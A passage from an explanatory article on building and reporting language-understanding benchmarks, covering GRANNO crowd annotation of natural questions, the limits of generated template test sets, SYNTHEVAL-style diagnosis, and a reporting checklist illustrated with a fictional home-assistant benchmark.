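6. Use this model to pick five new candidates for each utterance that is still unlabelled, and repeat until a round produces no new labels.

For "what is the longest river in California?", the worker would select "river that traverses california and that has the largest length". The stiff wording does no harm, because only the user's sentence goes into the dataset. Since nobody has to reword the canonical utterances, the grammar can generate far more of them. Herzig and Berant used about 350,000 for their two subjects, which covered about 90% of the natural questions. Paying for rewordings had limited the number to fewer than 7,000.

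With the existing labels hidden, GRANNO labelled 89% of the questions in GeoQuery and Scholar for $155, while collecting rewordings had cost $515. The following figures are the average accuracy of parsers trained on each kind of data and tested on natural questions.

| Training data | Accuracy on natural questions |
| --- | --- |
| Canonical utterances reworded by workers | 51.3% |
| Natural questions labelled with GRANNO | 70.6% |
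| Natural questions labelled by simulated workers who make no mistakes | 75.8% |
| Natural questions with their original labels | 84.9% |

GRANNO closes more than half of the gap between the first row and the last, at less than a third of the cost of rewording. Workers' mistakes account for about five of the remaining 14 points. Some mistakes were understandable. For example, the answer to "What is the lowest elevation in California?" could be a place or a height.

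These results are about training data. A tester who uses GRANNO to build a test set has to be stricter about errors, because a wrong label makes a right answer count as wrong. Workers chose the expected canonical utterance more than 85% of the time in every round, and many of their other choices meant the same thing. But a perfect system could still lose several points if the labels are unchecked, so a second person should confirm them.

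Leaving out the unlabelled 11% of questions makes the test easier, because they are likely to be the ones that the grammar can't express or whose words are furthest from the canonical ones. If a system gets 90% of the labelled questions right, its accuracy on all of them could be anywhere from 80.1%, if it gets every unlabelled question wrong, to 91.1%, if it gets every one right. An expert could label the remaining questions by hand.

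GRANNO needs utterances to label, and a new product has none. Campagna and colleagues collected a reasonable substitute by showing crowd workers a sheet of phrases for 15 of the assistant's skills, taking it away, and asking for commands the workers would find useful. The workers therefore had to choose the request and most of the wording themselves. The team also took descriptions from IFTTT but edited them first. For example, they changed "Message my partner when I leave work" to "Message John when I leave work", so the parser did not have to identify the partner. Each such edit is defensible, but together they can make a natural test set resemble a generated one.

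### Keeping the generated set for diagnosis

A tester who uses a natural test set to estimate how often the system fails its users can still use the generated set to help find out why, since a program can produce hundreds of sentences that share one suspected difficulty. Bentham and Srikumar recommend using InfiniteScienceGym this way, to complement tests on real research data.

*SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) used templates this way to examine classifiers that decide whether a text is positive or negative. A language model wrote 100,000 sentences, and software selected the 10,000 on which that model and the classifier disagreed most. People looked for recurring mistakes in these and turned them into templates. One classifier, based on the RoBERTa language model, was 92.4% accurate on a standard test, but its accuracy on the new templates ranged from 0% to 100%. It was always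 right about sentences like "I don't find anything awful to say about this book", but only 10% of the time about ones like "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong."

An average over these templates would be meaningless, because people chose them to make the classifier fail. Developers need the score for each template. Training on a few hundred sentences that end with "I was wrong" would probably raise the score on that template without making the classifier better at understanding changes of mind, so developers should keep the natural set out of training and use it to check whether a fix has helped.

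### A reporting checklist

Readers can judge a benchmark score much better if its report includes a few facts that testers usually know. The example below is for HomeTalk, a fictional benchmark of 12,000 commands for an assistant that controls lights and heating.

| What to report | Entry for HomeTalk |
| --- | --- |
| Who or what wrote the sentences | Two developers wrote templates and a program filled them. Nobody reworded the results. |
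| Number of templates | 40, with 300 commands each |
| Overall score | 94%, with a margin of 5 points based on the variation between templates |
| Score per template | 99% to 100% on 36 templates, and 41% to 48% on the four that contain "except" |
| Matched natural sample | Of 400 logged requests, each from a different user, 300 had the same meaning as a HomeTalk command, apart from names. The assistant got 82% of these right in the users' wording and 95% in the template wording. |
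| Natural requests without a match | 100 of the 400, of which the assistant got 55% right |
| Population the claim covers | English-speaking users of the assistant in October 2026 |

The scores per template show that the assistant can't reliably handle commands like "turn off every light except the one in the hall". The overall score of 94% hides this weakness because only a tenth of the templates contain such a phrase.

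The matched sample isolates the effect of wording, which lowers this assistant's accuracy by 13 points. Adding the unmatched requests gives an estimate of accuracy for users as a whole. The assistant handled 246 of the 300 matched requests and 55 of the 100 unmatched ones, so its overall accuracy is 75% (301 of 400), with a margin of about 4 points. A product page that advertised 94% accuracy would imply a 6% error rate, less than a quarter of the estimated 25% that users experience.

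If a model or crowd workers reworded the sentences, the report should also say who checked the rewordings, how many they checked and what share had changed in meaning. The population entry should specify whom people were addressing. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that people write less politely and less grammatically to AI assistants than to human agents, so transcripts from a company's human helpline are a poor sample for testing its chatbot.

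A tester without a natural sample should write "none" in that row and limit the claim to the generated examples. For HomeTalk, the claim would be that the assistant correctly carried out 94% of commands generated from 40 templates.
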